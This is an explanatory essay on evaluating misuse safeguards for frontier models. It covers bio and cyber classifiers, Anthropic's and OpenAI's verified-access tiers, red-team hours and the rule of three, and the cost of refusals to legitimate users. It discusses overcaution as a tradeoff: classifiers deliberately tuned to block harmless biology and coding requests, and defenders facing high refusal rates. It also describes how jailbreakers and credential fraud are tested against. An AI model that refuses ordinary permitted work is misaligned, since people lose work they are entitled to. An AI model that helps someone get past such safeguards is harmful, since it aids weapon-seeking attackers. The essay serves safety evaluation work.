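The target for skilled individuals covers two very different people, the scientist and the practised jailbreaker. Classifiers are a poor defence against the scientist, whose questions resemble honest research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The main safeguard against the scientist is therefore restricted access, with professional biology withheld from the public product and available only to verified researchers.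 Classifiers and bans matter more against the jailbreaker.

The evidence would have to cover both people. A red team would attack the public product, and other testers would apply for restricted access with false or borrowed credentials. The developer could not claim that verified users are harmless, so a third exercise would check whether monitoring catches a verified account whose use shifts from vaccine research towards weapons.

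State programmes are a realistic concern. The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, cited by Anthropic, concludes that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. To guard against these attackers, the developer would offer the most sensitive abilities only to a short list of organisations, require security keys, monitor use closely and protect the weights at about RAND SL4 or above. A classifier would be only a minor layer of defence.

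No developer could claim that its safeguards would withstand a state, because its tests are too small to show that. Suppose government specialists find no successful attack in 5,000 hours. By the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for failed attacks, finding one would take at least about 1,667 hours on average, assuming a constant chance of success per hour. Fifty people working full time would exceed that in a week, with 2,000 hours. The developer can report how long the testers worked and what they tried, and it can show how fast it can close access.

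### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies already sell models with different levels of safeguards to different customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

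By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Help Net Security. Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can use the model through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security limits what customers can do with the model instead of checking who they are, so it would need its own target and test.

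OpenAI's scheme grew out of a programme that began in February 2026 with OpenAI verifying individuals' identities automatically, so that safeguards would get in the way of their security work less often. By late 2026, OpenAI had three tiers:

| Tier | Who can have it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | anyone with access to the model | standard |
| Daybreak Blue | approved individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments | fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
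| Daybreak Red | approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models |

OpenAI also requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable cyber model, which it introduced in November. Approved customers still have to switch on the reduced safeguards, so two employees of the same company can have different safeguards at the same time. The tiers also vary by model, so Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

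*Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for high-risk cyber help, such as getting past a login. The Blue version answered about 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Somebody who lies to get Blue access therefore gains very little of this kind of help. For Red, the developer has to rely much more on identity checks, monitoring and legal agreements, so a design target for Red should describe the applicant whom the vetting must catch.

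### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker whose jailbreak slightly shifts the classifier's judgement may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. The classifier it added after the Amazon report caused more false alarms during ordinary coding.

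At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. People with biology questions were affected much more, because the company had blocked almost all such questions. It accepted this so that everyone else could use the model weeks or months earlier. In August 2026, a retrained classifier reduced the biology blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, although virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

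False alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. As a made-up example, suppose users ask a million biology questions in a day and 50 are dangerous. A classifier that catches all 50 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops about 10,000 honest questions, or 200 for every dangerous one. Anthropic reduces the effect on honest users by passing blocked questions to a less capable model, usually one of its Opus models. This also means the safeguard withholds only the extra capability of the stronger model.

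Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The complaint is strongest for small teams and independent researchers, who normally can't apply for Red. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Fable 5's limits on AI research who argues that concentrating such abilities slows science and harms humanity overall.

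Developers can reply that safeguards are improving on both counts. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says it is just as robust. A classifier can achieve both if it has learned to tell a nurse's question from a weapon maker's. But Anthropic did the measuring itself, and outsiders could check the robustness claim only by running the same attacks on both versions. A target could help if it also limited false alarms, such as by allowing no more than one in a thousand ordinary medical questions to be blocked, so that a developer could not meet it by refusing everything.

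### How a rating ages

Any result needs a date, a model version and an access tier, because later changes can make it wrong. Someone may publish a jailbreak, the developer may loosen a classifier to please honest users, or an open-weight model may catch up. Other steps in building a weapon may also become easier, so that the same answers do more harm.

A yearly review would miss much of this. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to keep attacking the deployed model, with months to search and the same access to new public methods that a novice has. A developer could also require a new rating immediately after certain events, including a new model version, a published universal jailbreak or a change to who qualifies for a tier.

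A developer should also specify beforehand which result would change its decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic for not doing this with its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Expert graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

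### Objections to publishing targets

A published target could help attackers. If a developer states that its safeguards should withstand 200 hours of expert work, a criminal group knows roughly how much work to plan for and can see what the developer didn't plan for. This is a serious reason not to publish test questions, classifier details or successful prompts. It is a weaker reason to withhold the attacker class and the hours, since attackers can learn much the same by trying. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a redacted version, partly because some details are commercially sensitive.

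A company's lawyers may be more reluctant than its security staff to publish a precise target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat companies' published safety frameworks as a way to hold the companies accountable. A promise that attackers will need two days of evasion work per answer is easier to prove broken than a promise of "robust safeguards". Voluntary publication therefore puts the most precise company at a disadvantage. A common format that applied to every developer would remove part of that disadvantage, though each could still choose a target that is easy to meet.

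Exact figures can also make an estimate look more certain than the evidence supports. The 25 deaths a year in the invented example depended entirely on a guess about how many people would try. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warn that very cautious assumptions can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer could publish the measured effort as a firm result and the expected harm as a range, along with the assumed number of attackers.
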